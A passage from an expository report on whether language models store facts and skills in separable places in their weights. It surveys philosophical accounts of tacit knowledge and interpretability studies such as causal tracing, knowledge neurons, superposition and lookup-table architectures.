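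Paraphrases also test only one use of a piece of knowledge, because they ask the same question in other words. Davies's definition requires only a common cause for a given pattern of questions. Evans noticed that a state of tacit knowledge usually serves one purpose, such as understanding sentences, while a belief can serve any number. The belief that a mushroom is poisonous can lead someone to avoid eating it, warn a friend or plan a murder. Even if all of Budding's premises are right, she has established only something like separability. It remains open whether the same internal cause also operates when the model plans a route or works out which country the tower is in.

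She adds that the same rule can be tacit in one sense and explicit in another. Suppose researchers find the component responsible for a rule and describe exactly what it encodes. The rule was tacit in the sense that finding it took special tools, but explicit in the sense that it could always have been described in principle. On this reading, whether knowledge is tacit depends partly on how hard it is for people to find, so better tools could make tacit knowledge explicit without any change in the network.

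### Three candidate answers

One answer to this report's question is that the knowledge in weights is procedural. Ramsey and colleagues described their small networks this way, though without using the word, and Davies's doubts about distributed representation support the same view. Cummins's discussion of the chess program gives the general principle that a system does not know a rule merely by executing it. If this answer is right for language models, an attempt to change one fact should either disturb unrelated answers or change little beyond the wording used to train the change. A fact learned through one kind of question should often be missing when another kind of task needs it. Partial success in isolating facts would not refute this answer, because even the tower subroutine was partly separable. Clearer evidence of procedural storage would be a change that failed to carry over to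 other tasks.

Few philosophers defend the declarative answer for weights, but some machine-learning research leans towards it. As Budding presents their work, Meng and colleagues treat certain MLP layers as a store of paired entries, in which a key such as "Space Needle" retrieves values such as its location, and they update a fact by replacing an entry. If such a store existed and a general process read it, a model edited to place the tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, give directions to it from the Colosseum and include it in a list of Roman sights, without further edits. Smith's two conditions should then hold for the same set of weights, meaning that a reader could find the statement there and that changing it would change the model's behaviour.

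Budding's answer, that language models can have tacit knowledge, fits neither description. Clark's two scales also allow for a position in between. On this view, when researchers intervene at the right place, the model's answers to paraphrases of a question should change together, and most other facts should stay the same. The model might draw some of the conclusions that depend on the changed fact and not others, because a common cause of its answers to one pattern of questions need not affect its answers to other questions. Davies defined systematicity relative to a pattern, so a model may also have tacit knowledge of some facts and not others. Its answers about the location of the Eiffel Tower, which training texts mention in thousands of different sentences, might have a single cause, while a fact that appeared in the training texts a few times in one wording might be no more than a habit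 of completing that sentence.

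## Whether a network stores each fact in its own place

Each fact in a logical database has its own line, so it can be separated from the others. Much of the research on facts in language models began with the guess that training produces something similar to those lines, and researchers then looked for them inside the network.

### A language model in place of a database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the comparison between language models and databases. A knowledge base holds triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and a user queries it by leaving one slot empty. Petroni and colleagues turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and gave them to several language models. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word above all others. The best model was BERT-large, a transformer that fills in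 a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

On 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. It did best on one-to-one relations such as capital cities (74.5%) and worst on relations where both sides can have many partners (24.3%). A conventional knowledge base, built by running an extraction program over Wikipedia sentences that stated the same facts, scored 33.8% with an "oracle" that matched the names in the sentences to the names in the questions, and 6.1% without it.

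However, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, so a good part of BERT's score needed no knowledge of the particular subject. Some of its mistakes look like guesses of this sort. For the sentence "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT ranked "Hess", "Hermann" and "Schmidt" above "Hamburg". Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences. Their test also scores only the answers, so the subroutine that gave the Eiffel Tower's country could get full marks even though its facts are built into its program steps.

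### Keys and values in an MLP layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a place in the transformer where such a database might be. MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they read each of these layers as a memory:

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

This is the earlier formula for an MLP layer, with *W*₁ renamed *K* and *V* standing for *W*₂ with its rows and columns swapped. Each row of *K* is a key, and the row of *V* with the same number is its value. The layer scores each key by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the input vector *x* and adding up the products. The function *f* turns negative scores into zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds up the results. Each key-value pair corresponds to one neuron, and the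 neuron's activation is its key's score after *f*.

In the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention in earlier layers has already brought information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", so *x* there roughly stands for "Eiffel Tower". In a simplified layer with only three keys, one matches text about the Eiffel Tower and scores 3, one matches text about landmarks in general and scores 1, and one matches text about tennis and scores −2, which *f* turns into 0. The output is 3 times the Eiffel Tower value plus the landmark value. If the Eiffel Tower value favours the words "Paris", "France" and "iron", the output pushes strongly towards them. The model adds this output to the vector at "Tower", and attention in a later layer can carry it to the final "in", where the model predicts the next word.

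If the Eiffel Tower had its own neuron, a researcher could change the tower's stored location to Rome by overwriting one value. But that value would also hold the tower's material and country, so overwriting all of it would remove facts the researcher wanted to keep.

Real layers are less tidy. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, collected the 25 training passages that scored highest on each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial. One key responded to passages ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. A value's top-ranked word was rarely the next word of its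 key's highest-scoring passage. The two matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, far above chance (0.0004%), and almost never in the lower ten.

Another measurement counts against the idea that each fact has its own neuron. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of passages, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. When a single memory's top word did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues gave good evidence that MLP layers recognise patterns and respond to them, but most of the patterns they found were not facts, and most of the responses came from several memories combined.

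### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a fact takes effect while a model is running. The method that they describe in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, causal tracing, breaks the model's answer and then tries to repair it one piece at a time. For the Eiffel Tower it goes like this:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher feeds in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records the vector at every position after every layer, along with the probability of "Paris".
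2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which thing the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one vector, at one position and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the researcher checks how much of the probability of "Paris" has come back.

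The third step has to cover every position and layer. For a sentence of ten tokens and a model of 48 layers, that makes 480 restored runs for a single fact. Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P(Paris, clean) − P(Paris, corrupted)

indirect effect of a vector = P(Paris, vector restored) − P(Paris, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the name's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Vectors at the end of the sentence in the top layers also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there.

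To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the last token of the name, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. When they held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. So a clean early vector helps because the middle MLP layers turn it into something useful, and this processing is complete by the higher layers.

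Meng and colleagues concluded from this that the network's middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies a subject and output properties of that subject, which attention then copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, chance in training determines which layer stores it.

The noise in causal tracing hides the whole subject, so the method finds where the network processes information about the Eiffel Tower. It doesn't distinguish the location of "the tower is in Paris" from that of "the tower is made of iron". Restoring the best single vector also repaired less than half of the damage on average. Causal tracing measures activations, so whether it shows which weights to edit is a separate question.

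### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already tried to trace facts to individual neurons rather than whole layers. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* they studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they wrote several sentences with a blank for "Dublin". They then raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. For each sentence they picked out the neurons with the highest totals, then kept only those that most of the sentences shared, on the theory that the others reflected vocabulary or grammar.

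Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Their interventions are better evidence than this count. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The same interventions on neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. They also tried to rewrite facts by changing the values attached to the knowledge neurons, which made the new answer the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases. Changing the same number of random neurons never did this.

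These effects are real, but the right answer keeps 71% of its probability on average when its four neurons are turned off, so most of its support must be elsewhere. Facts must also share neurons. Dai and colleagues worked with 27,738 facts, which at 4.13 neurons each would need about 114,600 neurons if none were shared. BERT-base has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so each must serve about three of these facts on average. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none (0.09).

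Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the whole idea in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They ran Dai's search on a rule of English grammar, that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones, and it worked just as well. The same neuron in BERT turned up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another for most combinations with "this" or "that". When they switched off the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" became less likely, but so did "scattered", which can go with a singular noun though it occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons track which words occur together. Changing the neurons also reversed only 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural at most.

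They concluded that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. If the same search finds neurons for both a fact and a grammatical habit, then finding neurons doesn't prove that a network holds a statement. Facts could still be stored separately, because a habit can have its own place too. Their causal tracing result is stronger evidence against each fact having a fixed place. When they traced individual sentences, the split between an early place and a late place was missing for grammar and for many facts, so the pattern that Meng and colleagues found in the average of 1,000 facts doesn't hold for every one of them.

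### Recall in several steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model recalls a fact from its weights. They took about 1,200 sentences that each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on. They found that the models recalled a fact in three steps.

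In the first step, the early MLP layers enrich the subject by adding many associated properties at once to the vector at the last token of its name. To measure this, the researchers converted the vector into a ranking of words and calculated the share of the top 50 that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share approached 50% in the later layers. Cancelling ten early MLP layers cut it by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

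Next, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the end of the sentence. Attention in the upper layers then uses it to extract the matching property from the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position for 68.2% of the sentences, and in the output of at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. Extraction involves more than copying, because the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector beforehand.

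An attention layer consists of several parallel units called heads. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, and some heads encoded hundreds of them. So some of the factual associations are in the attention heads, outside the layers that Meng and colleagues identified.

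Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) then found that recall follows several routes. *Summing Up the Facts* measured how much each component of Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, raised or lowered the score of each possible next word. It sorted these contributions into four kinds. Subject heads read the name and promote properties of the subject. Relation heads read the rest of the question and promote every answer of the right type, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and MLP layers also promote answers of the right type. The invented scores below show how the four kinds could combine for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of".

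| Component | France | Paris | iron | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed head | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

"France" gets the highest score because it is the only word that is both a property of the Eiffel Tower and a country. The subject head alone can't separate "France" from "Paris", and the relation head alone can't separate "France" from "China". Subject heads also promote properties that the prompt doesn't ask for. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head in Pythia still promoted "basketball".

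In this account, no component contains the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The model reaches the answer by adding up contributions that are each too weak or too vague to settle it alone. Disabling one component would usually leave the others still pointing to France. The later part of recall therefore looks more like a procedure than a table lookup. The best candidate for a lookup is still the enrichment step, where the MLP layers respond to a name with a bundle of properties. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah tried to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron. This is difficult if the network doesn't use individual neurons as its units of storage.

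### How shared weights can hold separate facts

Researchers call any property that a network represents, such as "this text is about basketball", a feature. A network may represent a feature with a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, rather than with a single neuron. If every feature needed its own neuron, a layer with 4,096 neurons could represent only 4,096 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works because few features are relevant to any one piece of text, so they rarely interfere with each other.

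*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews research that consistently finds that trained models store facts at the "asymptotically optimal rate", meaning that as the number of facts grows, the number of weights needed to store them grows no faster than theory requires. A model that reserved a neuron for each fact would probably waste a lot of space, so networks have a reason not to store facts that way.

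Facts that share weights can still be changed separately, as a memory with two weights shows. The question about the Eiffel Tower has the code (1, 1), and the question about the Colosseum has the code (1, −1). The memory answers by multiplying each number in the code by the corresponding weight and adding the results. With weights (2, 1), the tower gets 2 + 1 = 3, which stands for "Paris", and the Colosseum gets 2 − 1 = 1, which stands for "Rome". Both answers use both weights. If the tower moves to Lyon, which has the number 5, we can add 1 to each weight to get (3, 2). The tower then gets 3 + 2 = 5, and the Colosseum still gets 3 − 2 = 1.

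No weight in this example is dedicated to either fact, yet each fact can change without the other. The fact about the tower is stored along the direction (1, 1), and a change along that direction doesn't affect the Colosseum because the two codes are at right angles. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that because all the weights take part in every answer, no belief is a separate cause. The example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, but it doesn't show whether training gives real facts codes at right angles.

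Changing one fact can alter others when there are more facts than weights to hold them. Two dimensions have room for only two codes at right angles, so a third question with the code (1, 0) would overlap with the tower's code and get the answer 2 before the change and 3 after it. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/64, and far more than 4,096 directions can fit with overlaps of this size. A change to one fact would then affect an unrelated one by less than 2% of the size of the change, and a neuron that ignores weak signals could remove much of that effect.

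Real codes aren't random, however. The vectors for the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower are probably similar, so a change to one is more likely to disturb the other. Small disturbances also add up when many facts change. Facts in superposition are therefore partly separable, and similar subjects interfere most.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) applies the idea to factual recall. In its idealised example, an MLP layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature for the basketball player, which then activates other features, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". As in the key-value reading, the weights store associations, but between directions instead of neurons. This would explain why searches for knowledge neurons found partial and shared ones. To find directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations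 as a longer list of features with few active at once. However, the individual neuron may be a better unit than superposition suggests, if the claim in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) holds up.

### What recent work has changed

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents the finding that MLP layers enrich the subject as the standard account. There is less support for the claim that this applies to transformers in general. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and confirmed that early MLP layers play a key part in storing facts in GPT-type models. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, however, it found facts concentrated more in attention. The classic experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so some of their findings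 about where facts are stored may be specific to that design.

Another study, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), reported highly local storage. The researchers gave models many prompts about the same person or thing and looked for MLP neurons that responded reliably at the last token of the name. They found such "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B. When they suppressed the cells for one entity, the model could no longer recall facts about it. Activating a single cell was often enough to make the model produce facts that fitted the entity. They found candidates for such cells in the early layers of seven models from five families.

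Both results come from Qwen models, though one places facts mainly in attention and the other finds crucial neurons in the MLP layers. Both can be right if the neuron identifies the entity and other parts of the network supply its properties. The researchers' description of the neurons as "access points" fits this reading. Similarly, losing the index card that gives a book's shelf number can stop a reader from finding the book, even though the card doesn't contain the book's text.

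The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) emphasizes the opposite view, that a fact is not retrieved from a single place. Redundancy would help explain why Meng and colleagues recovered less than half of the lost probability from their best single vector, and why the facts Dai studied mostly survived the loss of their neurons. It is also compatible with entity cells if it comes after the network has identified the subject.

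### Subjects come apart more easily than facts

GPT-style models read from left to right, which explains much of this pattern. When the model processes "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the MLP layers have no information about whether the sentence will ask for the city, the material or the engineer, so they add many of the tower's properties at once. Interventions there tend to add or remove these properties together, which makes the knowledge appear grouped by subject. The type of question matters more at the point where the model has to give the answer. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at that point and found them grouped by relation.

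So the models that researchers have examined, the largest of which have about seven billion weights, meet one part of the separability test. Researchers can often find where a network responds to a particular subject, and in some cases they can disable that response without disabling the same response to other subjects. The evidence that a single fact has its own place is weaker. Nobody in these experiments found a neuron or a layer used only for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and the number of facts relative to the number of neurons makes it unlikely that networks generally store facts this way.

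A fact could still be separable as an association between two directions, one for the Eiffel Tower and one for Paris. To show this, a researcher would have to change that association in the weights and check that the network still outputs that the Eiffel Tower is made of iron and that Tokyo Tower is in Tokyo. Meng and colleagues attempted this with the edits that Budding cites, which they based on their tracing results.

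## Whether facts and skills are stored apart

A network might store facts apart from skills even if it has no separate place for each fact. Human memory seems to be divided in this way. People with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text without remembering any of the practice sessions. Some patients whose neostriatum, a region deep in the brain, works poorly remember the training sessions but fail to learn the habit being taught. Psychologists call such a pair of opposite failures a double dissociation.

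In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in transformers by comparing the MLP layers with two parts of attention. The query and key weights determine how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier position. The value and output weights determine what information it receives from that position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the query-key weights could make the final "in" draw mainly on "Tower", and the value-output weights would then determine which of the tower's properties reach "in".

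### Random sequences and graph searches

For the declarative task, Peng and colleagues had a small transformer with 25 million weights memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying one takes 11 bits, and specifying a whole sequence after its first token takes 63 × 11 = 693 bits. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The researchers measured storage as the number of bits the model saved compared with blind guessing.

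The procedural task was to search a graph of 32 points joined by lines. The input listed the lines, the start and the target, and the model had to write out the steps of the search. In a small example, the start is point 0, which connects to 1 and 2, point 1 also connects to 3, and the target is 3. Breadth-first search checks all the neighbours of the start before it goes further, so it follows 0–1, 0–2 and 1–3. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, so it takes 0–1 and 1–3. The test graphs were new to the model, so memorising the training graphs would not have been enough.

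The researchers first trained the whole network on 196,000 random sequences and on breadth-first search, until it held about 3.6 bits per weight and solved 93% of the test graphs. Then they froze everything except one type of module and trained that module on either depth-first search or a new set of sequences. The MLP layers have almost four times as many weights as either part of attention, so they also tried updating only a random subset of the MLP, with about as many weights as one part of attention.

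| Part updated | Accuracy on depth-first search | Old sequences kept after learning it | New sequences stored (bits per updated weight) | Breadth-first steps still right after storing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | about 91% | 54% | 1.54 | 23% |
| Value-output | about 91% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49% |
| MLP subset | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 60% |

The second and fourth columns show the double dissociation in learning. Attention learned the new procedure better than an equal number of MLP weights did, while the MLP stored new sequences more efficiently. But the division is a matter of degree. The full MLP came within a percentage point of attention on depth-first search, and attention's value-output weights stored more than 80% as many bits per weight as the MLP.

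Forgetting followed a different pattern. The query-key weights could learn depth-first search with little harm to stored sequences. The value-output weights learned it equally well, but updating them destroyed about four-fifths of the old sequences, more than updating the MLP did. After storing new sequences, no model could still write out a complete breadth-first search, whichever part the researchers updated. The last column uses a more lenient measure, the share of single steps that the model got right when given the correct steps before them.

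### Stored information and access to it

To explain the mismatch, Peng and colleagues reset one part of a trained network to random values, retrained the whole network, and measured how quickly it recovered the lost ability. For breadth-first search, the network recovered fastest after they reset the MLP and slowest after they reset all of attention, so most of the procedure was apparently stored in attention.

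They used a stricter version of the test for the sequences. After resetting a part, they retrained the network on only 10% of the old sequences and tested it on the other 90%. A random sequence cannot be worked out from other random sequences, so if the network could reproduce any of the 90%, those sequences must have survived the reset, and retraining could only have restored access to them. When the network held few enough sequences for either part of attention to have stored them all, resetting the query-key weights left 42% of the sequences excluded from retraining recoverable, and resetting the value-output weights left 35%. Resetting the MLP left none.

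The researchers concluded that the MLP stores the sequences and attention gives access to them, which would explain why changing the value-output weights does so much damage. In another run, they mixed 1% of the old sequences into the depth-first training. The share of old sequences that survived an update to the value-output weights then rose from 19% to 76%, but the share that survived an MLP update rose only from 28% to 56%. Mixing in a small share of the old sequences can restore access, but it does less to restore content that training has overwritten.

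The evidence is weaker when the network is closer to capacity. At a load that would fill three-quarters of the MLP's capacity, the network recovered only 3% to 5% of the untrained sequences after either part of attention was reset. Peng and colleagues suggest that access to a larger memory is harder to restore, but attention may also have held more of the content than they suppose. At the heaviest loads, up to 0.26% of the sequences survived a reset of the MLP, so some must have been stored outside it.

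### The same test on a pretrained model

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion weights. The procedural tasks were predicting the output of a short program, turning a conversation into a command for other software, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The declarative task was learning the answers to about 15,000 factual questions.

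Attention again learned all three procedures better than the MLP did. On program outputs, updating the query-key weights gave 29.4% correct answers and updating the value-output weights gave 29.2%, against 21.1% for the MLP. The MLP did better on facts, and by a larger margin. It learned 92.2% of the answers, while attention as a whole learned 46.5% and the query-key weights alone learned 1.0%. After training on program outputs, the model with updated query-key weights still answered 67.2% of the factual questions it had answered before, compared with 33.0% for the value-output weights and 6.8% for the MLP.

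The last two figures reverse the order from the small network, where updating the value-output weights did more harm than updating the MLP. Peng and colleagues explain this by saying that realistic tasks also draw on facts, so the training provides a little of the reminder that restored access in the earlier experiment. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly on Qwen. They also didn't include an MLP subset matched in size to attention this time, so the MLP's large lead on facts may partly reflect its greater number of weights.

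An experiment on training data suggests that the MLP stores more than facts. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks first on sequences generated by simple rules, such as sorted lists and lists with the duplicates removed, and then on ordinary text or code. The first stage made the later training more efficient. To find out which weights were responsible, they kept either the attention weights or the MLP weights from the first stage and reset the rest. Keeping attention helped most for pure computer code, as one would expect from Peng's results, but keeping the MLP helped most for ordinary English. Sorted lists contain no facts about the world, so the MLP layers must have learned something else from them that was useful for language.

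### Removing the weights that few texts use

Weights can also be divided by how many texts depend on them, regardless of layer type. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this within the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. It measures curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises after a small change to the weights in a particular direction.

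A passage that the model has memorised word for word usually depends on a few directions with high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them breaks the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so these directions look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, and the directions that most texts share stand out. For example, a direction with a curvature of 50 for one passage and zero for 999 others has an average of 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand has an average of 1.

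Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. In three MLP layers, they kept the directions with the highest average curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and removed the rest. On passages that the original model had recited almost perfectly, the edited model was exactly right only 3.4% of the time. The effect on other abilities depended on the type of task:

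| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

One set of trivia questions shows the difference between the second and third rows. After the edit, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% when it had to answer from its weights, but only from 76% to 72% when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit damaged the model's ability to produce information unaided much more than its ability to read and use the same information in its context.

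The model's accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, since it came from an earlier model with different training data. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that a network may store common and rare facts differently.

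A person would call adding three numbers a skill, but the edit harmed arithmetic more than it harmed factual recall, as if arithmetic were memorised. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell by a third, while its score on computer science questions stayed the same. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums separately, or precise calculation may depend on easily disrupted weights that the model rarely uses for other text. In the second case, those weights would hold a real procedure, and low average curvature would not reliably indicate memorisation.

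### Which training documents an answer depends on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. They studied 5 million training documents and two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions on short sums, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

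For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the worked steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for slope questions often explained the method instead, as a formula or a few lines of code.

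A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation between mathematical questions, the researchers used control questions that were worded similarly but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

Ruis and colleagues call what the model takes from these documents procedural knowledge, but the term describes the subject of the documents more than the form of storage. A formula for slope, which is a statement on the page, contributes in the network to an ability to handle new numbers. The slope method is more reusable than the facts, since one document supports many answers. But the reuse is narrow, because the correlations appeared within one type of problem and usually not between types.

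The study covered only a sample of the training data, so it may have missed documents with a stronger influence. Its estimates also included only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed, although attention is where Peng and colleagues found most of their procedure. The result also seems to conflict with Merullo's finding about arithmetic. If models learn general methods for sums, it is odd that sums depend on weights that few texts use. The sheep problem suggests that the method (multiply, then add) may come from widely shared weights and the final total from weights that few texts use, which could reconcile the two findings. But the two groups studied different models, so this is a guess.

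### Whether procedures need larger changes

Facts and procedures may also differ in how complicated a change to the weights each requires. One measure of this is the change's rank. The rank of a table of numbers is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), the rank is one. LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning, saves memory by allowing only low-rank changes. Changing a 4,096-by-4,096 table freely means adjusting almost 17 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 128 adjusts about one million.

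Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that this is too few for procedures. They trained models to conduct three kinds of customer-service conversation: booking travel, solving problems with the video-call program Zoom, and handling insurance claims. Each kind followed a flowchart that the models never saw. Another language model scored how well each conversation followed the procedure, on a scale of 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 and got no better at higher ranks. On insurance claims, a procedure with 55 steps, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA scored at most 2.10. A second judge also scored full fine-tuning higher, but by smaller margins.

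The researchers then examined the changes that full fine-tuning had made. On average, a table's change had an effective rank, a measure of how many patterns it draws on, of between 761 and 1,026. The best rank-128 approximation would have captured only 43% to 51% of the total squared size of the changes. The MLP layers had the highest ranks.

These measurements don't establish that high rank is peculiar to procedures, because Dennis and colleagues did not fine-tune the same models on facts and measure the rank of that change for comparison. Full fine-tuning also moves every weight a little, and some of that movement may add to the rank without helping with the procedure. All three procedures were of one kind, all the models came from the Qwen family, and every LoRA run gave the same rank to all layers. The gap on the Zoom conversations was much smaller, with LoRA at 4.14 against 4.50. In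 Peng's small network, a LoRA update to the MLP learned depth-first search with about 86% accuracy, though that network could already do a related search. The results are a practical reason to be careful with LoRA when teaching long procedures, but they provide little evidence about how a network's storage of procedures differs from its storage of facts.

### A lookup table built into the network

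Engineers can also impose a division by design. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a table called Engram to a transformer. At each position, Engram works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula turns each group into row numbers in a very large table.
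3. The network fetches those rows, which contain numbers learned in training.
4. A gate compares them with the current vector at that position and gives a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the fetched information by this number and, after some light processing, adds it to the vector.

The formula uses only the tokens, so "Big Apple" retrieves the same rows in an article about New York as in a joke about fruit. The gate is meant to block the retrieved information when it doesn't fit the context.

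The researchers compared two models of 26.7 billion weights, trained on the same text and using the same number of weights per token. The first was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer has many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. For the second, they removed some of these blocks and gave the 5.7 billion freed weights to Engram. In smaller trials, models did best when Engram's table had 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any one token. At about 60%, the advantage disappeared because too few weights were left for computation.

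The lookup table helped more with reasoning than with factual questions, although one would expect the opposite. The score rose from 50.9% to 55.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table lets the model recognise common phrases in earlier layers, which leaves more layers for other work. An ordinary model may need six layers to work out that "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" belongs to the name of a particular person. To support this explanation, they found that the vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model, which has the table, most resembled those after about layer 12 of the model without it.

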